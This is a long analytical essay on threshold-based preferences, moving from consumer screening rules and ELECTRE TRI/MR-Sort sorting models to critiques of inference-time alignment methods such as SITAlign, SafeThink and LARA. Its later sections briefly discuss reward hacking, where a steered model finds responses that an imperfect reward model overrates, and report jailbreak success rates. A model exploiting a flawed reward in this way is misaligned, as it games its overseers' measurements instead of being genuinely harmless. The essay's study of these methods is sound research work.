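People do still screen options by thresholds. Someone looking for a flat in a large city cannot weigh rent against floor area for 3,000 listings, so she filters out the expensive and distant ones and compares the few that remain. Market researchers call those few her consideration set. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, treat the choice of a filter as a separate decision, in which consumers balance getting a good product against the effort of thinking.

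In the studies that Ding and colleagues review, people use thresholds more when a choice is complex, when they are short of time and when they are distracted. That may explain part of the gap between stated thresholds and choices. The tourists saw two treks at a time and the Canadians saw two oils. With only two options, people can weigh everything, including a violation of their own threshold. The same people might have applied their thresholds strictly to a list of 200. Surveys that offer two options at a time may therefore underestimate how useful thresholds are for long lists, such as the hundreds of candidate responses a language model can generate.

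Direct questions about screening can work well if asked in the right way. In an experiment with mobile phones, respondents with an incentive to answer carefully wrote instructions for an agent who would select a phone for them. They could write thresholds, trade-offs or a mixture. The researchers then asked which of 32 phones they would consider, and repeated the exercise three weeks later. The free-form instructions predicted the consideration sets better than answers to a structured questionnaire, and about as well as established models that infer people's rules from their choices. In a second experiment with cars, which had many more criteria, the additive models performed poorly and inferring screening rules from choices was not feasible, but written instructions still worked.

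Those respondents had advantages over people who marked unacceptable levels in ordinary surveys. They stood to gain from giving accurate instructions, and they could qualify a threshold ("under $200 unless the camera is excellent") instead of ticking a box. Their answers also faced an easier test, because the researchers were predicting which phones they would seriously consider, not which one they would buy. The result supports stated screening rules more than it does bare thresholds.

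Models with screening rules predict choices better than additive models in some product categories, but in others the data do not rule out a simple weighted sum. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed theories of choice, designed experiments and tested the theories on 250 people recruited online, who chose between products using ratings from experts of different reliability. Over five rounds, the prediction error of the best theory fell by about a factor of ten.

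Two theories survived. In one, people add up the ratings, weighting each expert by her reliability raised to some power. The power differs from person to person. A power near zero makes all the experts count almost equally, while a large one lets the most reliable expert outweigh all the others together. In the other theory, people sometimes add up the ratings and sometimes just follow the most reliable expert who prefers one of the products. Neither theory contains a threshold, but the experts' ratings were only 0 or 1, so people could not have set one at an intermediate level. The study is more useful as a warning that choices alone may not reveal whether a person is using weights or a rule that allows no compensation, because sufficiently unequal weights produce the same choices as such a rule.

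### Screening trades instead of levels

Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, propose a rule that allows some compensation but rejects large sacrifices. A person accepts a new option in place of a reference option if

largest gain − M × largest loss > 0

where the gains and losses are the differences on each criterion, and a higher M makes her less willing to accept a loss.

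When M is 1.5, a user who starts with the partial answer B, at (4, 5), accepts the near miss D, at (9, 3.9). She gains 5 points of helpfulness and loses 1.1 of harmlessness, and 5 − 1.5 × 1.1 is positive. A hard threshold of 4 on harmlessness would have discarded D. She refuses the full answer A, at (10, 0), because she would gain 6 points and lose 5, and 6 − 1.5 × 5 is negative. Many users would want roughly these results.

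The rule compares a gain on one criterion with a loss on another, so it depends on units just as weights do. If we multiply the harmlessness scale by four, she refuses D as well. With M below 1, the rule can also make her switch back and forth between two options. When M is 0.5, she would swap B for A because 6 − 2.5 is positive, then swap A back for B because 5 − 3 is also positive.

Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy have tested the rule only in simulation. They report that with M at 1.5 it disagreed with a weighted sum on 86.5% of 5,000 random pairs of options. That figure is surprisingly high because an option whose largest gain is more than one and a half times its largest loss will usually have the higher weighted total too. They also simulated agents that follow the rule and recovered each agent's M from its choices with an average error of about 0.04. So M would be easy to estimate if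 people chose this way, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

### Predicting a choice and restraining it

The tourists and the Canadians could all name thresholds for several criteria at once, but how easily people answer is a poor guide to whether their answers predict their choices. A developer has to check that separately. Sawtooth Software tells customers who insist on asking about unacceptable levels to hold back some choice questions and use them to decide how heavily those levels should count. Similarly, after a user sets a harmlessness threshold of 4, a chat assistant could show her a few pairs of responses in which one meets the threshold and the other is more helpful but falls slightly short. If she regularly prefers the more helpful one, the system should treat her threshold as soft.

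That test assumes the aim is to predict her choices. A threshold can also be a decision she makes in advance about how to behave, because she expects to be tempted. A tourist who decides at home to spend no more than $450 on a trek may regret paying $575 in Rwanda. A parent who blocks dangerous instructions on a family account does not want the system to relax the block because someone keeps clicking on such instructions. In these cases the threshold was supposed to prevent violations, so a model that learns from violations to weaken it would defeat its purpose.

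A user who regrets breaking her threshold and one who never meant it strictly may click on the same responses, so the system cannot use their choices to distinguish these two kinds of threshold. It has to ask which kind the user means. This adds a question for each threshold, but people can answer it in words. Active-MoSH, a system for exploring trade-offs interactively, lets users make this distinction by adjusting soft and hard thresholds separately.

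## ELECTRE TRI: learning thresholds from examples that users have sorted

ELECTRE TRI sorts options into ordered categories, such as "reject", "acceptable" and "good". Yu introduced it in 1992 as part of a family of methods that Bernard Roy had started in 1968. Each criterion has a weight, a soft threshold that an option may miss if it does well on other criteria, and a lower, hard threshold that it must meet.

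A boundary with one level per criterion separates each pair of neighbouring categories. Ersek Uyanık (2023) explains in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* that the usual procedure compares an option with the highest boundary first and then works downwards. It stops at the first boundary whose levels the option meets on enough criteria, and puts the option in the category just above that boundary.

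"Enough" means that the weights of the supporting criteria add up to at least the majority level λ, usually between 0.5 and 1. Three more numbers per criterion determine what happens when an option falls short of the boundary. Each is a distance below the boundary, not a level on the scale. A shortfall no larger than the indifference threshold q makes no difference. If the shortfall reaches the preference threshold p, the criterion gives the option no support. If it reaches the veto threshold v, the option is blocked whatever its other scores.

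### One response, step by step

Suppose a user sorts responses on five criteria, with these weights and boundaries:

| Criterion | Weight | Boundary for "acceptable" | Boundary for "good" | Response's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0.20 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Brevity | 0.15 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Politeness | 0.15 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

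The majority level is 0.6, and every criterion has q = 1, p = 2 and v = 4. A shortfall s between q and p gives partial support of (p − s)/(p − q), and a shortfall between p and v gives partial opposition of (s − p)/(v − p).

Start with the boundary for "good". The response reaches it on helpfulness, brevity and politeness, which give full support. It misses on accuracy by 1.5 points, so accuracy gives half support. It misses on harmlessness by 3.5 points, so harmlessness gives no support and opposition of 0.75. The weighted support is

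C = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.70

That would be enough, but the opposition from harmlessness also counts because it is greater than C. The method multiplies C by (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.70), which gives about 0.58. This is below 0.6, so the response is not "good".

Compared with the boundary for "acceptable", the response falls short only on harmlessness, by half a point, which is within the indifference threshold. So the support is 1 and the response is "acceptable".

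The user would struggle to predict this result. With its other scores fixed, this response needs a harmlessness score of about 4.51 to count as "good". If its accuracy rose to 8, 4.3 would be enough. Neither figure is among the numbers she entered, because the minimum harmlessness score depends on the response's other scores.

### From 31 numbers to 16

With n criteria and k categories, the user needs n weights, n(k − 1) boundary levels, one majority level and 3n indifference, preference and veto thresholds, or nk + 3n + 1 numbers in all. For five criteria and three categories, that is 5 weights, 10 boundary levels, 1 majority level and 15 indifference, preference and veto thresholds, a total of 31. If those 15 thresholds can differ between the two boundaries, they become 30 and the total rises to 46.

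Five of these 31 numbers are redundant. Ersek Uyanık points out that under the usual procedure the indifference threshold can be absorbed into the boundary. A user who wants 8 but doesn't mind 7 can set the boundary at 7 and shorten the other two distances by a point.

MR-Sort, short for majority-rule sorting, simplifies the model much further. On each criterion, an option either reaches the boundary or doesn't, and it passes if the weights of the criteria where it reaches the boundary add up to at least λ. Without vetoes, this takes nk + 1 numbers, or 16 in the example.

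However, the simplification changes the result. Helpfulness, brevity and politeness have a combined weight of exactly 0.6, so MR-Sort sorts the same response as "good", and would do so even if the harmlessness score were 0. The user can prevent this by adding a veto for each criterion, which brings the total to 21, or by giving harmlessness a weight above 0.4, so that the other criteria cannot reach 0.6 without it.

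### Weights as votes

A weight in MR-Sort is the number of votes a criterion gets. It isn't a rate for trading harmlessness points against helpfulness points, so it doesn't depend on the units of the scores. When the units change, only the boundaries need converting. Mousseau, in *Eliciting information the relative importance of criteria*, argues that a weight's value means nothing without the rule that uses it. He therefore designed DIVAPIME, a program that asks people to compare fictitious options and derives a range for each weight from their answers.

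Voting also tolerates the inconsistency that led Larichev to distrust numerical weights. With three criteria and a majority level of 0.5, an option must reach the boundary on at least two criteria whatever the weights are, as long as each is below 0.5.

The non-compensatory sorting model, which Bouyssou and Marchant analysed in 2007, represents the user's preferences with a list of sufficient combinations of criteria instead of weights. This is more general, because some lists cannot be expressed with weights. Suppose a user accepts any response that is helpful and accurate, or harmless and brief, but no other pair of these qualities is enough. The weights of each accepted pair must total at least λ, so all four weights must total at least 2λ. But the weights of helpfulness and harmlessness must total less than λ, and so must those of accuracy and brevity, which would make all four total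 less than 2λ. Ersek Uyanık cites work by Sobrie and colleagues showing that MR-Sort still approximates such rules well.

ELECTRE TRI includes both simple methods, hard thresholds and weighted sums, as special cases. If λ is 1 and the indifference and preference thresholds are 0, an option must reach the boundary on every criterion, so all the boundaries are hard thresholds. If each boundary is at the top of its scale, the indifference threshold is 0 and the preference threshold is the full length of the scale, then each criterion's support rises in proportion to its score, and the method compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. Between these extremes, thresholds determine what counts as good enough on each criterion and weights determine which misses are tolerable. A user who says "I want it short, but I can live without that if everything else is fine" needs both thresholds and weights.

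### Learning from sorted responses

Few people would fill in 16 numbers, let alone 31. Instead, they can sort some responses and let a computer find numbers that reproduce the sorting. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (2021) defines the problem as finding the weights, majority level and boundaries that best reproduce the user's assignments.

Even three sorted examples can narrow the range of possible thresholds. The earlier responses A, B and C score (10, 0), (4, 5) and (0, 10) on helpfulness and harmlessness. No weighted sum ranks B first, but MR-Sort can reproduce the decisions of a user who accepts B and rejects A and C. In that model, a response must meet both thresholds to be accepted, and the threshold must be above 0 and at most 4 for helpfulness, and above 0 and at most 5 for harmlessness.

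For more examples, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem. If the user called a response "acceptable", the criteria on which it reaches the lower boundary must have a total weight of at least λ, and those on which it reaches the upper boundary must have a total weight below λ. Which criteria these are depends on the boundaries, which the computer must also choose, so it needs a yes-or-no variable for each combination of example, criterion and neighbouring boundary. That can mean up to 1,000 variables for 100 examples with five criteria and three categories. Leroy and colleagues formulated this as a mixed-integer linear programme in 2011. Ersek Uyanık reports that standard solvers can handle up to about 100 examples, and that larger sets require a heuristic, which searches for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. Sobrie and colleagues used a heuristic to predict the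 scores that doctors give patients before surgery.

The problem is much easier if somebody fixes the boundaries first. In *Using assignment examples to infer weights for ELECTRE TRI method*, Mousseau, Figueira and Naux took the boundaries and the indifference and preference thresholds as known, and inferred the weights and majority level by linear programming. This makes sense for someone who finds levels easier to state than weights, because she states the thresholds and the computer works out the weights from her examples.

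### How many examples, and which ones

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy depends heavily on which examples the user sorts. If a single threshold on one criterion decides the result, and she sorts 19 responses whose scores are spread at random over the scale, the gap between the highest rejected score and the lowest accepted one will average about 10% of the scale. If the computer instead always picks a response in the middle of the remaining gap, four answers reduce it to about 6%. With several criteria, many random examples give almost no information about a particular threshold, because the other criteria already decide the result.

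The three responses above leave such a gap. A new response at (5, 6) must be accepted because it beats B on both criteria. A response at (2, 5) could be accepted or rejected, since the helpfulness threshold may be anywhere between 0 and 4. In 2002, Dias and colleagues proposed detecting such cases by adding the new option to the examples in each category in turn and checking whether any model still fits. If a model fits for only one category, the assignment is certain.

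Another method, SMAA-Tri, samples many models that fit the examples and counts how often they put the option in each category. If all helpfulness thresholds from 0 to 4 are equally likely, about half the sampled models accept (2, 5). A different assumption about which thresholds are likely would change that figure, and the user has said nothing to justify any such assumption. The response at (2, 5) is a good one to show her next because either answer halves the range of possible thresholds.

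Ersek Uyanık selects every question in this way. To find out which combinations of criteria are sufficient, the system shows the user an option that is excellent on some criteria and poor on the rest, and the user says whether it is satisfactory. If it is, every larger combination that includes those criteria is sufficient too, so the user doesn't have to judge those. The system then finds each boundary by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

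The user answers questions only about options and categories, not weights or thresholds, but there are many questions. Four criteria allow 168 lists of sufficient combinations, and seven allow more than 2.4 trillion. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so the worst case takes at least eight questions for four criteria and 42 for seven. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, each boundary level takes up to four more questions. A user with four criteria and two categories might therefore answer 24 questions instead of stating MR-Sort's nine numbers. Ersek Uyanık names the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle to practical use. Some of the options would also be bizarre, such as a response that is as helpful and as dangerous as possible.

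### When the examples conflict

*An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) assumes that users make no mistakes when they sort examples, but people do. Its method only determines whether a model can reproduce all the examples. Tlili and colleagues later extended it to find a model that violates as few constraints as possible. When no model can reproduce all the examples, other tools identify the ones that conflict, so that the user can reconsider them.

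But examples can conflict even when the user has made no mistake. Suppose a user adds up helpfulness and harmlessness and accepts any response with a total of at least 10. She accepts (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), and rejects (9, 0) and (0, 9). Her judgments are consistent, but no MR-Sort model fits them. To accept (10, 0) and (0, 10) while rejecting (9, 0) and (0, 9), a model would need a threshold above 9 on each criterion and would have to accept any response that meets either one. It would then reject (5, 5), which meets neither.

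A program that discards as few examples as possible could drop (5, 5). It would then learn a rule that accepts only responses with a score above 9 on one of the criteria, so it would reject a response that scores 9 on both. Dropping (9, 0) or (0, 9) would also remove the conflict, but each would lead to a different rule. A better remedy is to allow partial support between the indifference and preference thresholds, because the full ELECTRE TRI model can represent her weighted sum exactly. But that requires more numbers and makes the optimisation problem non-linear and hard to solve.

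The categories may also distort the examples. Larichev's four-class experiment suggests that a computer might learn thresholds that people adopted only to simplify the sorting.

### Experts who stated thresholds directly

In applied work, analysts often do ask people for thresholds. *A multiple criteria methodology for prioritizing and selecting portfolios of urban projects* (Barbati, Figueira and colleagues, 2018) sorts 20 restoration projects in the historic centre of Naples into four priority levels, using eight criteria. The analysts first asked an expert for the boundaries between the levels, but he found giving them "rather difficult". He was also uncomfortable describing a central example of each level. He was happier describing any representative project, so the analysts switched to ELECTRE TRI-nC, a variant that uses such examples in place of boundaries. They drew the scales on paper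 and constructed the examples with him.

They obtained the indifference and preference thresholds by comparing pairs of projects. The expert regarded a project that made 35% of a building usable as equivalent to one that made 20% usable, but considered one that reached 50% significantly better. (In the published figures for restored area, a difference of 500 square metres is significant and one of 1,000 is negligible, so the two thresholds were probably swapped.) Barbati and colleagues report that the veto thresholds were "easily assessed", though these took more work than the other thresholds.

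The hardest question concerned weights. Four experts ranked cards that named the criteria and inserted blank cards to show larger gaps in importance. They were then asked how many times more important the top criterion was than the bottom one, and struggled until the analysts rephrased the question in terms of votes. This is weak evidence that thresholds are easier, because different people answered the two kinds of question, and the analysts relied on their own impressions to judge one kind easy and the other hard.

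The weights also mattered less than the effort put into them would suggest. Barbati and colleagues tried six sets of weights, with the weight on tourism ranging from 1.6% to 18.7%, and 14 of the 20 projects got the same result every time. When they changed the representative projects, preference information and veto thresholds together, many projects could belong to two or more levels, and the expert rejected the outcome. They did not vary these separately, so it is unclear which change caused this.

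Abastante, Corrente and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses*, asked two experts for thresholds to rank six designs for the reuse of Turin's former stock exchange. They used ELECTRE III, which compares options with each other but has the same three kinds of threshold. It took four meetings over about two months to collect all the preferences, including the weights. The experts set a veto on six of the eight criteria:

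| Criterion | Indifference | Preference | Veto | Largest actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of works | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Maintenance cost | 0.1% | 0.3% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Net present value | €100,000 | €200,000 | €1,000,000 | €998,299 |
| Payback period | 1 year | 2 years | 15 years | 2 years |
| Impact on architecture | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Jobs created | 1 or 4 | 2 or 7 | 10 | 36 |

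(The smaller thresholds for jobs apply up to 20 jobs.) The vetoes on length of works, maintenance cost and payback period had practically no effect, because the designs differed too little on these criteria. The designs never differed by more than the indifference threshold on length of works, so that criterion could not separate them at all. But the veto on jobs was enough by itself to stop four of the designs from being judged at least as good as either of the other two, which created 43 and 48 jobs. A display of the largest differences between the designs would have shown the experts which thresholds could affect the ranking.

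Unlike ordinary users, these experts also worked with analysts and had criteria that were mostly in familiar units, such as months and euros. Rivera, Coello Coello and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization*, say that perhaps the strongest criticism of such methods is that it is hard to find precise values for weights, majority levels, and indifference and veto thresholds, which are "unfamiliar for typical DMs" (decision makers). They recommend accepting a range for each number, and claim that people are more comfortable giving ranges. Their experiments used simulated decision makers, so they did not test this. The claim is plausible for someone who knows that a delay of "one or two years" would matter, but less so for a chat user, who may not know whether a two-point difference in a harmlessness score is large.

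## SITAlign: thresholds applied while a language model writes

A harmlessness score has no familiar unit, so a developer who wants to use thresholds in a chat assistant must first find out which scores are good enough. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) used another AI model to find this out for SITAlign (satisficing inference-time alignment), a method that maximises one reward while keeping the others above thresholds.

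SITAlign changes the probabilities with which a language model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), without retraining the model. Chehade and colleagues chose this approach because acceptable thresholds vary between users, contexts and tasks, and retraining a model for each would be too expensive. They also argue that weights for conflicting criteria are hard to determine, and that a weighted sum wrongly assumes people want as much as possible of everything.

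### Choosing the next token

At each position, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens from the model. For each candidate, it estimates the score that the finished response would get on every criterion, by completing the response and passing the result to the reward models. Then it computes a Lagrange multiplier for each threshold and gives candidate z the weight

p(z) × exp[(Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + … + λₙQₙ(z)) / b]

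Here p(z) is the model's original probability for the token, Qᵢ(z) is the estimated final score on criterion i, and λᵢ is the multiplier for that criterion's threshold. The number b sets how closely the system keeps to the original probabilities. The system draws one token in proportion to these weights, adds it to the response and starts again at the next position. A 200-token response needs at least 2,000 trial completions, even with only one per candidate.

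Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. The response so far is "The quickest way is to", and for simplicity there are only two candidates, "burn" and "call". The model assigns them equal probability, and they would lead to equally helpful responses. On a scale where 0 is the best score, the estimated harmlessness is −16 after "burn" and −10 after "call", so the average is −13. If the threshold is −12, the system has to raise the probability of "call" to two-thirds, which requires a multiplier of about 0.12 when b is 1.

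The system would still write "burn" a third of the time, because the threshold applies to the average over the candidates. At the next position it tries again to reach −12, perhaps by steering towards a warning. But if none of the ten new candidates leads to a score of −12 or better, no reweighting can meet the threshold.

Computing the exact multipliers takes many small steps, which is too slow to do at every token. Chehade and colleagues therefore use a quadratic approximation that gives an answer in one step. With one threshold t and b equal to 1, their formula comes to

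λ = (t − m) / s

where m is the average estimated score of the candidates and s is the average of the squared scores. If the result is negative, λ is 0.

In the wasp example, m is −13 and s is 178, so λ is about 0.006 instead of 0.12. The probability of "call" rises from 50% to only 51%, and the average harmlessness rises only to about −12.95. A standard quadratic approximation would divide by the variance of the scores, which is 9, and bring the average to about −12.04. The published formula gives the same result if 13 is first added to every score and to the threshold, because the average score is then zero and s equals the variance. Adding 13 doesn't change the responses or what the user wants, yet it makes the threshold far more effective. Chehade and colleagues may have dealt with this in their code, but the result of the published formula depends on where zero falls on the reward model's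 scale.

The score estimates are also optimistic. The method estimates the final score on each criterion by assuming that a model aligned for that criterion will write the rest of the response. In the earlier example, the full answer A scored (10, 0) and the refusal C scored (0, 10). After the first few words, when both are still possible, the estimates could be close to 10 on both criteria, although no response achieves that. A harmlessness threshold of 4 would then have no effect until the response had gone so far that a safe ending was hard to reach. It is defensible to leave the model free for as long as it can still recover, but by the time the threshold takes effect, the safest ending may be an abrupt refusal in the middle of an answer.

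### What the two bounds guarantee

Chehade and colleagues prove two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal solution. They measure the shortfall in the Lagrangian, which adds the helpfulness, the penalty for diverging from the original model, and each criterion's surplus or deficit multiplied by its λ. Extra helpfulness can offset a missed threshold in this sum, so neither bound guarantees that the system meets its thresholds.

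The first bound assumes that the system knows the right multipliers. The shortfall is then small if the ideal responses are close to what the original model would have written anyway. A companion result limits how far SITAlign can drift from the original model, but it assumes that all rewards are at least 0, while the harmlessness scores in the paper run from −36 to 0. (The theorem and its proof also disagree about length. In the theorem the limit becomes looser as responses get longer, and in the proof it becomes tighter.)

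The second bound covers the loss from approximating the multipliers. It grows with the size of the multipliers and with the largest threshold, so the guarantee is weakest for the most demanding users. If the system meets every threshold without steering, the multipliers and this loss are both zero.

This bound is weaker than it looks. Adding 100 to every score and threshold would loosen it without making any response worse. The proof also doesn't use the accuracy of the quadratic approximation. It replaces the error in the multipliers with the multipliers' largest possible size, so a much cruder approximation within the same range would get the same guarantee.

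### How an AI judge produced the threshold

Chehade and colleagues suspected that beyond a certain score, further harmlessness makes no difference to people. To test this, they had Zephyr-7B-β, a small open language model, write 20 responses to each of a set of prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the responses for harmlessness, from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether the responses in each bin were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% among responses scoring −12 or higher, so the researchers chose −12 as the threshold.

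A threshold stated in words, such as "nothing worse than borderline", depends on this kind of calibration, which GPT-4 can do for any reward model in an afternoon.

The 90% figure may be imprecise. The paper gives N as 20 and says each bin contains N responses. If that means 20 in total, 90% is 18 of 20 responses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

Chehade and colleagues take the levelling-off above −12 to mean that a higher score is unnecessary. But GPT-4 still judged about one in ten of the responses above the threshold to be harmful. The curve may level off because the reward model cannot distinguish these responses from the harmless ones. If so, reducing harm further would still be valuable, and with a better reward model the share of harmless responses would keep rising with the score. A user who learned that "good enough" meant one harmful response in ten might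 well ask for a stricter threshold, but with this reward model it would hardly help.

The 90% figure also comes from responses that Zephyr wrote without any steering, spread evenly over the bins. A system that maximises helpfulness subject to a harmlessness threshold tends to produce responses just above the threshold, where the harmless share is probably lower than in the top bin. The system may also find responses that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward too hard is certain to make the real results worse. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing reduces this problem. Satisficing should help with harmlessness, because the system stops optimising it once it reaches the threshold, but the system still maximises helpfulness.

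### Three comparisons with weighted decoding

The main rival in the experiments was multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. MOD also works without retraining the combined system. It takes one model for each criterion and merges their predictions for the next token according to a set of weights. Chehade and colleagues compared the two on three tasks:

| Data | Model | Criterion to maximise | Criterion with a threshold |
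|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH (assistant conversations) | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the unsteered baseline model and rated both from 1 to 10. A method's win-tie rate on a criterion is the share of prompts on which its response scored at least as high as the baseline's. SITAlign had a higher win-tie rate than MOD on the maximised criterion in all three tasks. The lead was 22.3% for helpfulness in the first task and about 10% in the second. MOD did better on the criteria with thresholds.

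SITAlign and MOD each won on one criterion and lost on the other, so the results don't establish Chehade and colleagues' conclusion that setting a threshold works better than maximising everything. A different set of weights might have given MOD more helpfulness and less harmlessness. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until it matched SITAlign on harmlessness, then compare their helpfulness. Researchers who work with weights do vary them. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) tested six methods over the whole range of weights for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They scored each method on how well it balanced the three. Their own method scored 0.797, and the best rival scored 0.750.

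The requirement that SITAlign had to meet was also lenient. Chehade and colleagues set it at a 50% win-tie rate on the criterion with the threshold, so SITAlign could pass even if GPT-4 judged the baseline's response more harmless on half the prompts. Because ties count in SITAlign's favour, a system only as harmless as the baseline would score above 50%. The baseline in the first task was a model aligned for helpfulness, so SITAlign could meet the requirement while being somewhat less harmless than the model it started from.

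One published example does show the kind of response that thresholds are supposed to produce. The prompt is a question about the tools needed to dismember a body. The decoder that maximises helpfulness alone lists some, and the one that maximises harmlessness alone produces a few panicked words. MOD refuses. SITAlign also refuses, but adds that someone who needs to deal with human remains legally should ask a funeral director or a medical examiner. This resembles the partial answer B, which no weighted sum would choose. But it is a single example, and a weighted system could plausibly choose such a response over a bare refusal too, since the added advice makes it more helpful and hardly less safe.

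### Raising and lowering the threshold

Chehade and colleagues also tested different thresholds on the first two tasks. A threshold of −12 for harmlessness and one of −0.5 for humour each gave a win-tie rate of 50%. A user could not have told from the numbers alone that these thresholds were equally strict. Stricter thresholds slightly raised the win-tie rate on the criterion they applied to and lowered it for helpfulness.

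At the strictest settings, the rates for harmlessness and humour levelled off. Chehade and colleagues take this as further evidence that a threshold is sufficient. But the same pattern would appear if the method could not make its responses any more harmless. It has only ten candidate tokens at each position, and its multipliers may be too small, as in the wasp example. MOD's higher win-tie rate on harmlessness suggests that more harmless responses were possible.

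In the experiments, −12 also has two meanings. In the calibration, GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses harmless at −12. In the evaluation, it rated the response at that setting at least as harmless as the baseline's half the time. These results are compatible because the first is an absolute judgement and the second is a comparison. But a user would probably accept "nine in ten are harmless" more readily than "half are at least as harmless as before", although both describe the same setting.

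### Is choosing a threshold easy?

Chehade and colleagues write that finding an appropriate threshold is "not particularly challenging in practice for a given reward model". This is largely true for a developer, who can find one using a reward model, a few hundred responses and an AI judge. It is much harder for an expert who has to set a boundary from scratch, as the expert in the Naples project did.

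But GPT-4's judgments determined what counted as harmful, and Chehade and colleagues decided that 90% was enough. No user set a threshold or saw the consequences of one. Each evaluation used the same threshold for everybody, even though the method's stated purpose is to accommodate thresholds that differ widely between people. The threshold of −12 is based on agreement between one reward model and one judge, and a different judge might have led to a different number even if no user's preferences had changed.

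GPT-4 also evaluated the results. If it scored polite but dangerous medical advice too leniently, the calibration would set the threshold too low, and the evaluation would miss the mistake because the same judge would give high scores to the responses that got through. A second judge would be a partial check, and a sample of human ratings would be a better one.

Harmlessness also suits this procedure because people readily divide responses into harmful and harmless ones. It is much less clear when a response is funny enough. Chehade and colleagues describe the experiment with bins only for harmlessness. For humour they use the 50% win-tie rate, a convention they adopted for consistency. But a user who wants a little humour in her answers has not asked for half of them to be at least as funny as before.

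The paper's remedy is to refine the threshold with human feedback, if available, but it doesn't explain how. A user could sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable, as with ELECTRE TRI. If her answers depended only on the score, six questions would narrow the threshold's possible range from 36 points to about half a point.

A user's judgments of harm depend on more than the score. She might find one in ten of the responses that pass at −12 harmful, so a single judgment is weak evidence of whether the threshold is right. To measure a 90% harmless rate to within five percentage points, she would have to judge about 140 responses near the threshold. That is too much to ask of one person. A developer could pool many users' judgments, but those users would then all have the same threshold again.

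Asking the user for the rate instead of the score is more promising. People can understand a limit such as "at most one harmful response in a hundred", and a computer can look for the score that achieves it. MultiRisk, a method for setting thresholds on several risks at once, works this way and offers statistical guarantees.

### The same calibration in a successor

No one seems to have independently replicated SITAlign's experiments as of late 2026, but four of its authors used the same approach in SafeThink, a later system for models that write out their reasoning before answering (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*). A safety model scores each step of the reasoning. If a step falls below the threshold, SafeThink discards it and has the model continue after the words "Wait, think safely". This is closer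 to a hard threshold than SITAlign's average, because a good candidate cannot make up for a bad one that the model writes.

Ghosal and colleagues calibrated the threshold almost exactly as before. They took 500 prompts designed to get harmful answers, generated 20 responses to each, sorted the responses into six bins by score and had GPT-4 judge their safety. About 90% of the responses that scored above 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, were safe. GPT-4 again judged the final results. Across five models, the share of successful attacks fell from 44% to 5%, while accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at about 63.5%.

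They also tested other thresholds. Raising the threshold from −0.3 to 0 made the models much safer without reducing their accuracy in mathematics. Raising it further to 0.3 added little safety, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.4% for one model and from 64.7% to 60.5% for another. This is better evidence for stopping at 0 than the calibration curve is, because it shows how much accuracy would be lost with a stricter threshold. A user could understand it too, since lost accuracy is easier to grasp than a reward score.

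The same threshold of 0 worked with a second safety model, which supports the claim that choosing a threshold can be easy, at least for safety. But both models are built to separate safe text from unsafe text, so zero on the rescaled score is probably close to a cutoff their developers had already set. Reward models for humour or helpfulness don't come with a cutoff like that.

SafeThink's results also raise a doubt about SITAlign's optimistic estimates. Ghosal and colleagues found that intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to keep the rest safe. A threshold that has no effect until a safe ending is almost out of reach would miss the chance to intervene early. Generating more candidates does not always help either. When the prompt was an attack, the best of 20 candidate steps from the unsteered model still fell below the threshold, and the model produced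 safe steps only after SafeThink added its reminder.

### Thresholds that can and cannot bind

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a separate group (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method called LARA, which computes one multiplier, λ, in advance and uses it for every prompt. Using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, the group searched for the λ at which average harmfulness just met the limit. In its simplest form, LARA then generates several complete responses to a new prompt and picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness.

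The limits Chittepu and colleagues chose show how little a threshold on a reward scale has to do with what a person wants. Average harmfulness had to be at most −4 for a Llama model and at most 0.8 for a Qwen model. They explain that the Llama model was already fairly harmless, so they gave it a stricter limit, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive one. They were adjusting the limit to what each model could achieve. Simon expected people to adjust their aspirations in the same way, but a user who cares about harm has no obvious reason to tolerate more of it from a weaker model.

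They also tried a series of limits for the Llama model:

| Highest average harmfulness allowed | Multiplier | Average harmfulness reached |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
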